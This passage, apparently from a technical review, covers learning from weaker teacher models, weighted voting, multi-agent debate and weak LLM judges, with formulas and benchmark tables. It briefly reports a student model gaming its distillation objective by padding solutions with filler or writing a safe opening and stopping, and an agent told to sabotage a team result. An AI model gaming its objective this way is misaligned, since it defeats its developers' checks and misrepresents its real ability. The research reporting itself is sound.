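The second row is the best test of learning from weaker models, because both sources were worse than the student and no program checked its answers. The student still gained six points in mathematics, though nearly half of that came from one of the four tests, where it rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. On coding benchmarks, it gained only 1.2 points, from 57.6% to 58.8%. A pair of sources closer in size (4 and 1.7 billion parameters) produced a slightly smaller overall gain in mathematics, to 21.7%. This fits the idea that the student learned from the difference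 between the sources rather than from how capable they were.

Yu and colleagues did not run plain matching with the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, so they have no direct comparison for the case in which both sources are weaker. Their closest result is from an instruction-following test, on which the expert scored 26.0% and the student 26.3%. Plain matching lowered the student's score to 25.9%. They suggest that the student absorbed some of the expert's limitations, but the change is too small to show much. Li and colleagues' experiments are much better evidence that plain matching to a weaker teacher does harm.

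### Changing the size of updates but not the goal

If a program can check answers, the student doesn't need a target from the teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), which uses verifiable rewards to decide which tokens to make more likely. The teacher affects only the size of some of these changes.

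At each position in the student's text, OPRD computes two lists of numbers with one entry per token. The first, g, is the ordinary policy gradient, which gives the change in each logit that the reward calls for. The second, d, is the teacher's logits after reinforcement learning minus its logits before it, centred on zero and scaled to length 1. OPRD then replaces g with

g_new = g + λ × (d · g) × d

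The product d · g, called the projection of g on d, measures how much of the update lies along the teacher's direction. Park and colleagues set λ = 0.5, which makes the projection 1.5 times as large and leaves the rest of the update unchanged.

In the three-token example, suppose the better weak model is the teacher after training and the worse one is the same teacher before training. If the student writes A and gets an advantage of 1, the ordinary update pushes A's logit up by 0.50. Training also made the teacher more likely to choose A, so OPRD increases the push to 0.75. Now suppose B is right and the student writes it. The ordinary push on B is 0.60, and OPRD raises it to 0.84, even though training made the teacher less likely to choose B. The product d · g is negative in this case, but it multiplies d, so the extra push is again in the direction of the student's own update.

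OPRD therefore never reverses an update. It multiplies one part of the gradient g by 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged, so g_new is zero exactly when g is zero. This means OPRD has the same stationary points (points where the gradient is zero) as ordinary training. A KL penalty changes these points, because it still pulls the student towards the teacher where the reward gradient is zero.

The proof applies to the logits at each position, but a real model uses the same weights at every position. Training can settle where updates from different positions cancel, and enlarging some updates more than others could upset that balance. So the proof rules out a direct pull towards the teacher, but it doesn't guarantee that the final model is unaffected.

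Park and colleagues compared OPRD with three other methods: GRPO without a teacher, plain on-policy distillation, and KDRL, which combines rewards with teacher matching and phases out the matching. The table's post-training scores are averages over five checkpoints, so they reflect how quickly the student improved as well as how much.

| Task | Teacher | Student before | GRPO | Plain distillation | KDRL | OPRD |
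|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B to 8B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 |
| Logic and puzzles, 4B to 8B | 44.7 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 |
| Code, 8B to 14B | 38.2 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use, 3B to 7B | 67.7 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 67.5 |

On mathematics and puzzles, plain distillation improved the student quickly and then levelled off near the teacher's score. OPRD improved the student about as quickly at first but kept improving it after that. OPRD reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO. When four specialist teachers taught one student, the student averaged 58.8% on the puzzle tasks with OPRD, compared with 47.7% with reinforcement learning alone and 43.1% with plain distillation.

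In all of these comparisons, as in the first experiment by Yu and colleagues, the smaller teacher started out stronger than its student and became the weaker partner only when the student overtook it. Even a half-trained teacher that scored 29.0% on a set of logic puzzles was well ahead of its student, which started at 11.0% and reached about 88%. The experiments therefore show how a student can avoid being held back after it passes its teacher, but they don't test a teacher that was weaker from the start.

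The comparison with GRPO also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Each method gets the same number of rollouts per update, but OPRD needs a smaller model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. That is reasonable for a developer who has such a model from an earlier generation, but a developer who has to train one first would save less compute, or none. OPRD also doesn't help on problems where all the student's attempts get the same reward, because there is no update to enlarge.

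Park and colleagues also tested W2S-OPD, which averaged 49.2% across a mathematics test and two kinds of puzzle, compared with 45.4% for GRPO and 60.8% for OPRD. They used the original work's settings without tuning them for these tasks, which may have put W2S-OPD at a disadvantage. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B averaged 46.6% over the course of their GRPO training, while the ordinary 4- and 0.6-billion-parameter models had brought it to 33.1% from about the same starting score. Differences between weak models can improve a stronger one, but reinforcement learning may improve it much more if a program can check the answers.

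### Learning from an earlier checkpoint's mistakes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, use a weaker model almost in the opposite way to a teacher. Their method applies to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the tokens of worked solutions. When a model already gives the correct tokens high probabilities, the gradients become small and progress slows. Chen and colleagues make the task harder by mixing in the logits of an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before it had learned as much:

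z_mix = λ × z_strong + (1 − λ) × z_weak

They compute the loss on the mixture, with the correct token as the target. Suppose the current model assigns probability 0.98 to the right token and 0.02 to a wrong one, while the earlier checkpoint assigns 0.60 and 0.40. With λ = 0.5, the mixture assigns the wrong token about 0.10. The push against a wrong token is proportional to its probability, so it is about five times as large in the mixture as in the current model. Half of that push reaches the current model, so the model still gets more than 2.5 times the push of ordinary fine-tuning.

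The stronger model has to compensate for the checkpoint's uncertainty, so it learns to separate right tokens from wrong ones more sharply. If the checkpoint stays fixed, the probabilities that minimize the loss at λ = 0.5 are

π_strong ∝ (true frequencies)² / π_weak

The weaker model's probabilities are in the denominator, so the stronger model moves away from continuations to which the weaker one gives too much probability. The ceiling argument doesn't apply, because the weaker model is no longer the target. A possible drawback is overconfidence. If two continuations are correct 70% and 30% of the time and the checkpoint gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the stronger model's best probability for the first is 0.78. This may improve accuracy on problems with one right answer, but it could make the model's probabilities a less reliable measure of its uncertainty.

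With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 69.1%, compared with 64.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. With Qwen3-8B-Base, average mathematics accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 66.7%, and the average on two coding benchmarks rose from 71.2% to 77.6%. These are averages over three runs. The earlier checkpoint isn't needed after training.

Mixing logits accounts for only part of this gain. The method also uses the two checkpoints to choose training examples, giving more weight to those on which the model's uncertainty has changed. On three benchmarks, this selection alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 54.1% to 56.3%, while the full method reached 59.9%. Chen and colleagues describe the weaker model as training alongside the stronger one, but their algorithm updates only the stronger one, so it is unclear how much the weaker model changes during training.

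### A higher score can make a worse teacher

Lu and Liu found signs in pretraining that a stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, and the 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8%. The difference may be partly noise, given how much the benchmarks varied between seeds, but the larger teacher's benefit to the student clearly wasn't proportional to its own score.

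Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of four teachers. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with additional GRPO training, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on the 2025 AIME. The best student came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that had also trained with GRPO. The two teachers without this extra training helped quickly on easier problems but soon stopped helping on harder ones.

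Wang and colleagues explain the results with a measure they call informativeness. They first compute each student solution's average advantage per token, which is how much more likely a token is under the teacher than under the student. They then subtract the average for wrong solutions from the average for correct ones. If correct solutions average −0.10 and wrong ones −0.05, informativeness is −0.05, and training discourages correct solutions more than wrong ones. Informativeness was negative throughout for the highest-scoring teacher, while for the most successful teacher it started negative and later became positive.

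However, informativeness doesn't explain every failure. Li and colleagues found that R1-Distill-7B failed to improve R1-Distill-1.5B, although it scored a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time. JustRL-1.5B did so only 73% of the time, yet training with it as the teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between it and the student. R1-Distill-7B was also slightly better at mathematics than JustRL-1.5B.

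The same 7-billion-parameter model made JustRL-1.5B worse when Li and colleagues used it as a teacher. The student fell to about the same level as it did with the much weaker R1-Distill-1.5B, below both its own starting point and its 7-billion-parameter teacher, so a better teacher doesn't protect a student from decline. Li and colleagues infer that the two R1-Distill models, which come from the same training process, give nearly the same probabilities on the student's text despite their different scores. Training replaced the student's better habits with theirs but didn't give it the larger model's ability to use them well.

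Similar habits in teacher and student may also explain why additional reinforcement learning made one teacher worse and another better. Li and colleagues compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One had been trained with GRPO directly from a base model, which is also what the student started as. The other was Qwen's standard version with extended reasoning turned off. The two scored about the same, but the GRPO teacher taught better, and its likely tokens overlapped more with the student's. The GRPO teacher that failed in the experiment by Wang and colleagues was built on the standard version. The two groups used different training problems, so this comparison is only suggestive.

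Even a compatible teacher becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off a student's long solutions and had its teacher finish them. When they cut after 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. A weaker teacher presumably starts with a smaller advantage, if any, and may lose it sooner.

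A developer can't rely on the distillation loss to reveal any of this and has to test the student's answers. In two runs by Wang and colleagues, the student's average advantage rose, which meant it was getting better at the objective, while its accuracy in mathematics fell. In one run, the student padded its solutions with filler, which diluted the penalties for bad reasoning. In the other, it wrote a safe opening sentence that the teacher rated highly and then stopped.

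## Answering together: votes, mixtures and discussion

Models that answer together usually have fixed weights, so a weaker partner can make the team's answers worse but can't degrade the stronger model itself. The harm ends when the weaker partner is removed, unless a developer saves the discussion and trains a model on it.

### When a majority vote does harm

Suppose a question has two possible answers. One model gets such questions right 90% of the time, and two partners each get them right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If the three models vote, the majority is right with probability

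0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792

The team scores 79.2%, almost 11 points less than its best member.

The partners change the result only when they agree with each other and disagree with the stronger model. They correct one of its mistakes on 3.6% of questions and overrule a right answer on 14.4%. With s for the stronger model's success rate and w for each partner's, the vote beats the stronger model if

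(1 − s) × w² > s × (1 − w)²

which is the same as

(w / (1 − w))² > s / (1 − s)

A model's odds of being right are p/(1 − p), where p is its success rate. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9, so for the team to do better than that model alone, each partner needs odds above 3, or a success rate above 75%. Two partners at 80% would raise the team's score to 92.8%.

### Weighting the votes

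A team can avoid this loss by giving better models more votes. If errors are independent, the best weight for a model on two-answer questions is the log of its odds:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The 90% model gets a weight of 2.20 and each 60% partner gets 0.41. Together the two partners have only 0.81, so the stronger model always decides the answer and the team scores 90%. It would take six such partners, all in agreement, to outvote it. Two partners at 80% have a combined weight of 2.77, so they can still outvote the stronger model when they agree, and the team keeps its 92.8%. With accurate weights and independent errors, adding a weaker model can't lower the team's score.

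Questions with more than two options need a different formula. A model that picks the right one of five options 40% of the time has twice the 20% accuracy it would get by guessing. But the two-option weight, log(0.4/0.6), is negative, so the model's vote would count against the answer it gives. With K options, accuracy p and wrong answers spread evenly among the other options, the weight should be log(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)), which is +0.98 in this case.

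Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tried both formulas on teams of open-weight models, with nine sampled answers per question for each team of three. Compared with an unweighted vote, the two-option formula lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while the corrected formula made almost no difference. Weights proportional to each model's solo accuracy raised the score slightly, by 0.3 points in teams of three and 1.2 points in teams of two. In the two-model teams, the corrected log-odds formula did 0.6 points worse than an unweighted vote. This is probably because the formula assumes that errors are independent, and they were not, since several of the nine votes came from the same model.

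Shared errors can make a vote much worse. If the two 80% partners always give the same answer as each other, their combined weight still outvotes the stronger model, and the team scores only 80%. The formula has counted one opinion twice. A common way to express the problem is the effective number of independent votes among N voters whose answers have an average correlation of ρ:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

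As the team grows, the effective number of independent votes levels off at 1/ρ. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares debating teams of one model family with teams that mix Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. On hard questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the correlation ρ was 0.85 within one family and 0.54 in mixed teams. Mixing families therefore raises the limit from about 1.2 independent votes to about 1.9. On hard grade-school mathematics, the limit rises from 1.7 to 2.9.

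Mixing families thus makes the votes more independent, but it doesn't make each vote more accurate. It would take about 40 independent models at 60% accuracy to match a single model at 90%, and no mixed team in that study came close to 40 independent votes. A developer choosing partners has to consider both accuracy and independence. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a selection method that scores candidates on solo quality, how rarely they fail on the same questions, and how differently they make predictions. Teams chosen this way consistently beat teams chosen on quality alone.

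### Mixing models or sampling the best one again

A developer who collects several answers per question can take them from different models or from a single model. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer, another model reads their answers and combines them, and the process can repeat in further layers. Self-MoA, published in 2025, takes all the answers from one strong model instead. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that repeated outputs from a strong model can beat a mixture. Qian also cites a 2026 comparison at equal compute in which debate or aggregation won at some budgets and a vote over one model's own samples won at others.

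Whether a vote with weaker partners beats resampling the best model can depend on how consistent the best model's mistakes are. Suppose the best model is right 70% of the time on two-answer questions and two independent partners are each right 65% of the time. A majority vote among the three would score 74.1%. A majority vote among three samples from the best model would score 78.4% if each sample had an independent 70% chance of being right on every question. But if the model always got the same 30% of questions wrong, resampling would leave its score at 70%, below that of the mixed vote.

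*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) makes a small direct comparison of same-model and mixed-model votes, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which individually scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. Before any discussion, a vote among three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 81.4%, while a vote with one model of each kind scored only 57.8%. The mixed vote also scored 9 points lower on commonsense questions and 7 points lower on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics. Replacing only one of the three copies with a weaker model changed the vote's score by at most 1.4 points on any of the three tests, because the two remaining copies could outvote the weaker model.

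Ferreira and colleagues found 19 combinations of team and task in which a team of weak and mid-level models beat its best member by at least 10 points on knowledge questions. However, they compared each team with a single answer from its best member, and repeated sampling from one model can also produce large gains. Llama-3.2-3B went from 17% to 45% on MMLU with a vote over nine of its own answers. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the scoring program had probably failed to find an answer in many of its single responses. Part of the advantage of weak teams may therefore come from having several chances to produce an answer the program can read, which a single model could also get through repeated sampling.

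### Discussion compared with a vote

In the usual form of multi-agent debate, each model answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the models vote. (Debate also has a separate use in oversight, where two models argue before a weaker judge.)

Discussion carries a particular risk for the stronger model, because it has more right answers to lose. If a model starts with accuracy p, corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share h of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

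(1 − p) × c − p × h

Suppose every model corrects 30% of its mistakes and abandons 5% of its right answers. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 9 points, while a model that starts at 90% loses 1.5. To break even, the 90% model has to be nine times as likely to correct a mistake as to abandon a right answer.

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) had two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, debate GSM8K problems. At the default settings, the models changed 434 answers from wrong to right and 168 from right to wrong. Yet the pair scored 62.4%, slightly below the 62.8% that the larger model scored alone. Most of the corrections were presumably to the smaller model's answers, since it scored 42.0% alone. With other sampling settings, the pair scored up to 3.9 points below the larger model.

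In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, discussion also increased the harm from including a weak member. Replacing one of three Llama models with the weaker Mistral model lowered the accuracy of the initial vote by 4.8 points on commonsense questions, 9.8 on MMLU and 5.0 on GSM8K. After two rounds of debate, the losses were 8.4, 14.2 and 8.4 points. Discussion still helped some teams, such as the one with one model of each kind, which improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. But that was 19 points below GPT-4o-mini's score on its own.

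When models in this study changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to give up a right answer if no other model agreed with it. Suspecting that the models were trying to please one another, Wynn and colleagues changed the instructions to promise a reward for correct answers. Changes from right to wrong did not noticeably decrease, and in many cases they increased.

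The largest comparison comes from Ferreira and colleagues, who had teams of models debate for three rounds. They compared debate with a vote over the same number of answers from the same models, without discussion. Debate scored 1.04 points lower than the vote across 80 teams of three different models, and 2.16 points lower across 30 teams with two copies of one model and one copy of another. Teams with four different models showed no clear difference. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four tasks for teams of three, with eight teams in each row.

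| Team | After debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4 | 89.3 |
| Three mid-level models | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Two mid-level, one weak | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Three weak models | 75.6 | 76.7 |

Going from three strong models to two strong and one weak lowers the vote's score by 1.0 point and the debate's by 2.0. For the mid-level teams, the drops are 1.1 and 2.1 points. These differences are only approximate because the rows contain different models, but they are consistent with the smaller study's finding that a weak member does more damage in a discussion than in a vote.

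The two studies disagree about how often individual changes of answer help or harm. Ferreira and colleagues found helpful changes in 7.6% of cases and harmful ones in 4.0%. Their models were mostly newer, which may explain part of the difference. Scoring may also matter, because a model in a debate often quotes other models' answers before giving its own. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a program that takes the first answer it finds will often record the wrong one, so they counted the last answer.

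Ferreira and colleagues also found that long discussions can fail because the transcript grows each round until it fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process, and the model then returns a blank answer. In one set of experiments with copies of the same model, debate appeared to be 1.84 points worse than voting. After they reran the affected debates with larger windows, the difference was only 0.06 points.

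In ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one round of discussion and then stayed about the same, so further rounds mostly add computation. In debates among copies of one model, three rounds used 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote over an equal number of answers, because each model had to reread the others' work.

Better instructions can reduce the harm. Srivastava and colleagues asked each model to look for errors in its own answer, criticize two other answers and change its own only if it could add a new reasoning step. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, the rate at which models adopted a wrong answer without new reasoning fell from 0.28 to 0.13. Teams of three copies of the same model scored 3.7 points higher in accuracy than with the usual debate instructions.

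Models may also have become harder to sway. Qian tested GPT-5.6 models and two open-weight models on 50 political and social questions that had no correct answer. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed, but in over 90% of comparisons, a model's final choice matched its first. A model can therefore sound agreeable without changing its answer, so tone alone is poor evidence of a weaker partner's influence. The study doesn't show that a stronger model would keep a correct answer when a weaker one disagrees.

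### Finding an expert and using one

Pappu and colleagues studied teams with larger differences in skill. Each team had four models, for example GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models answered alone, discussed the question for four rounds with no leader or assigned roles, and then voted. In some runs, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on the problem. The table gives percent accuracy on 100 problems per benchmark.

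| Benchmark | Best member alone | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
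| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. On these benchmarks, however, they choose the best member separately for each problem, so to match it a team must solve every problem that any of its members solves. That is much harder than matching the best single model. Compared with that model, the teams scored 10.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 0.5 to 2 points lower on the other four benchmarks. With 100 problems, those smaller differences could be due to chance.

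The results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that discussion can help a team benefit from a strong member. GPT-5 scored 29% and the others between 12.5% and 15%, so a vote without discussion scored only 14%. After discussion, the team scored 28%, so the weaker models must often have switched to GPT-5's answers. The team with the large loss on MATH-500 consisted of older models, the best of which was GPT-4o-mini, and they may have been worse at recognizing correct answers. Discussion also used more compute than the simple vote, whereas Ferreira and colleagues made a matched comparison.

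The researchers divide the shortfall into a failure to find the expert and a failure to use the expert once it is named. They conclude that using the expert is the main problem, but in their scores it accounts for most of the shortfall on only two of the five benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, naming the expert added 7 points and left the team 5.8 points short of the ideal. It also closed more than half of the shortfall on SimpleQA and MATH-500, but less than half on Humanity's Last Exam and none on MMLU Pro. Naming the expert gave the team information it wouldn't have in practice, because the researchers chose the expert by checking which models had done best on that problem. With this help, the teams beat their best single member on four of the five benchmarks, but they might not do so without it.

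The evidence that teams fail to use their expert is stronger in tasks borrowed from research on human groups. In one, a team of four models ranks 15 items by their importance for survival when stranded on the moon. A ranking's error is the total distance between the items' positions in it and in NASA's ranking. One model received NASA's reasoning. It had an average error of about 15 when it worked alone, but its team had an error of about 25 whether or not the other models were told which one was the expert. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

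The problem was combining informed and uninformed opinions rather than discussion itself, since a team in which all four models had NASA's reasoning had an error of only 16.2. In one conversation, the expert explained that a heating unit was not very useful because the crew was on the sunlit side of the moon and their suits controlled the temperature. A teammate acknowledged the argument but proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise.

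To test whether compromise was common, Pappu and colleagues had another model classify the conversations and checked a sample against human judgments. Teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further short of the expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on a task about choosing a student president. Teams whose non-experts deferred to the expert did better. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. Compromise probably also matters less for multiple-choice questions, where there is no midpoint between two answers.

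An automated search for better instructions reduced the moon team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still higher than the expert's 13.6 alone in that test. But the resulting instructions told the other models to copy the expert exactly, which leaves little reason to have a team.

Diluting each member's opinion can also protect a team. In another experiment, one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result. The team's performance hardly changed, apparently because the others diluted the saboteur's opinion just as they had diluted the expert's. A rule that makes models defer to one member would remove this protection if they deferred to the wrong one. The experiment didn't include an expert, so it doesn't show whether a team could resist a saboteur and follow an expert at the same time.

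### Who starts and who carries out the work

In a vote or a debate, the stronger model could answer the question alone. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, created a task in which it can't. Two models have to find a path through a six-by-six maze, but each sees a map with about half of the squares hidden. Together, the two maps show the whole maze. The models have to agree on every move, and nobody tells them how to describe positions. The score is

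(length of the shortest path − distance still to go) / length of the shortest path

If the shortest path has eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

Even when paired with an equal partner, a copy of itself, almost every one of the 32 models tested did worse than when it received both maps alone. Some of the misunderstandings were basic. For example, two copies of Grok 3 had trouble because one gave the row first in its coordinates and the other gave the column first.

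With unequal partners, it mattered who wrote the first message. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 opened by setting out a coordinate system, describing its map and asking for the missing squares, while GPT-4.1-mini did much less to establish a common description. In an example that Davidson and colleagues discuss, GPT-4.1-mini started and o3 partly copied its style, planning only the next few moves instead of sharing the full map. The weaker model influenced the stronger one's behavior within a single conversation, without any training.

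The researchers used this finding in a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model writes the opening of the conversation and a weaker, cheaper model then takes over. A single message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models. Since o3 had seen only half of the map by then, it could not have passed on a complete solution. The reverse order worked less well. The longer two weak models had been talking before o3 took over, the less o3 could improve the result. This suggests using the stronger model to set up a task rather than saving it for when something goes wrong.

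However, instructions from a stronger model don't always help. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) paired strong models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) with weak ones of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the paper's example, one model plans a solution and the other carries it out. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Task | Two strong models | Two weak models | One strong, one weak |
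|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 79.0 | 40.0 | 36.5 |
| Planning delivery routes | 83.0 | 69.3 | 65.0 |

The mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs of weak models on all three tasks. Wang and colleagues think the weak models had trouble following the strong models' complex reasoning. In the maze experiment, by contrast, o3's opening message mainly set up simple conventions that its partner could follow. Tandem training tries to make a stronger model easier to follow by teaching it to write text that a weaker one can continue.

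Strong pairs did better than both weak and mixed pairs, but it is less certain that weak pairs did better than mixed ones. In the example Wang and colleagues give of weak pairs doing better, both the weak pair and the mixed pair get the answer wrong. Replacing one of two strong models with a weak one caused the larger loss, 34 points in mathematics. A better division of labour may avoid much of that loss. Feng and colleagues' mixed search team, with the larger model in charge, lost almost no accuracy and responded 31.6% faster.

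### Weaker partners that helped

A weaker partner can also improve the joint answer. Srivastava and colleagues paired a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 62.8% on GSM8K, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 72.6%. After debate, the pair scored between 75.1% and 76.6%, depending on the sampling settings. The Llama model reached at most 74.9% when it debated with a copy of itself, so the weaker Qwen model was a slightly better partner.

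Larger gaps did more harm. Adding the two small Qwen models, which scored 42.0% and 62.8%, to Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model lowered the score from 86.9% to 76.0%. The partners' skill matters here as well as the gap, because two models that are often wrong can outvote one that is usually right.

Capability gaps don't fully explain how well two models work together. In the maze task, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Flash-Lite also gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1, but did well with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two models from other companies each scored higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with a copy of itself, although the differences were within the margin of error. Developers probably have to test a particular pair to find out whether the two models work well together.

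Mixed teams may also be better at correcting a shared mistake. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, when most members of a team started with a wrong answer, mixed teams corrected it after discussion 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But voting over more answers from the same mixed team usually helped as much as discussion and took less compute.

### Training on the transcripts

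If a developer trains the stronger model on past discussions, a team loss can lead to a decline in the model's solo score. This can happen when the model learns to imitate the transcripts, or when it trains on its own attempts, graded against the team's final answers.

*Debate, Train, Evolve* takes the second approach. Several models debate a problem until they agree on an answer. A model then trains with GRPO and gets most of its reward for matching the agreed answer, plus smaller rewards for format and brevity. No program checks whether that answer is correct, so when the models agree on a wrong answer, training rewards it. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in three of four attempts, but the agreed answer is wrong and only the fourth attempt matches it. Ignoring the smaller rewards, the wrong attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one gets −0.58.

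When the debates were good, training on them improved six models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus. The trained models scored 2.4 points higher on average than the debating teams whose answers they had learned from. But these models seem to have learned from debates among copies of themselves. Srivastava and colleagues did not report how the 1.5-billion-parameter model performed after training on its debates with the much weaker 0.5-billion-parameter model.

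Scores from before training suggest that the weaker partner would have made the training data worse. On GSM8K, two copies of the larger model agreed on or voted for the right answer 70.9% of the time at default settings. Replacing one copy with the smaller model lowered this to 62.4%, so the share of problems with a wrong training target would have risen from 29% to 38%. After training on debates among its own copies, the larger model reached 73.1%, close to the 72.3% those debates had scored. If training on the mixed pair's debates also brought the larger model close to the pair's score, it would stay near its starting score of 62.8% and miss the gain of about 10 points that it got from training with its own copies.

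Imitating the text of a debate is riskier. On GSM-Plus, ordinary fine-tuning on debate answers lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 61.8% to 58.3%, while GRPO raised it to 69.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model also lost slightly from imitation and gained 6 points with GRPO. The losses from imitation occurred without a weaker partner, and they resemble the loss that Liu, Ram and colleagues found when models copied their partners' correct solutions.

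Training on a team's answers can also fail when no partner is weaker. The headline gains mostly come from the best of six combinations of training length and sampling temperature. With one of the other combinations, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 72.6% to 3.3% on GSM8K, and the 8-billion-parameter one fell from 81.7% to 0.2%. A second round of debate and training usually added little and sometimes lowered scores. A lower sampling temperature kept the smallest model closer to its previous version and prevented much of the loss. A fair test of a weaker partner's effect would therefore need a control in which the stronger model trains for the same time on debates among copies of itself.

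The closest experiment with unequal partners is ILR (Lin, Cao and colleagues), in which the stronger model improved more than it did alone. But its rewards came from a separate reward model rather than from the two models' agreement, so a wrong answer they shared did not automatically become the target.

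## Being graded by a weaker judge during training

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, the reward depended on the answer that several models agreed on, so a shared mistake became a training target. A mistake can also become a training target when one partner does all the grading, because a judge can raise the grade of a bad attempt, unlike a partner that only contributes attempts. Developers use language models as judges for work that no program can check, such as medical advice, and a small judge costs much less to run on millions of attempts than a large one.

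The harm from a weaker judge depends partly on how often the judge is wrong, but even more on whether the model can learn to make the kinds of mistakes the judge accepts.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a judge passes correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, with no other pattern to its errors. If the stronger model is right with probability p, its expected reward is

t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p

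Subtracting the baseline removes the constant f. When the model's success rate rises by one percentage point, its reward rises by only t − f points. Statisticians call t − f Youden's index.

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its correct answers earn 0.2 above that average, and its wrong answers earn 0.3 below it. The difference is 0.5, half of what a perfect judge would give. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't restore the lost half, because the standard deviation of the rewards in this example is 0.49 with either judge. If f is larger than t, the difference is negative and training makes correct answers less likely.

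The model can learn even if most of the rewarded answers are wrong. On a hard problem that the model solves 10% of the time, this judge passes 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That means 8% of all attempts are correct and rewarded, while 27% are wrong and rewarded, so more than three quarters of the rewards go to wrong answers. But each correct answer is still more likely to be rewarded than each wrong one, so the average update moves the model toward correct answers.

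Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect GRPO over a whole training run. In their theory, wrong answers are eventually eliminated whenever t − f is positive, and errors only slow this down. When t − f is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. They tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python programs, randomly changing some of the grades. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy, and the table shows averages over five runs.

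| Correct answers passed (t) | Wrong answers passed (f) | t − f | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
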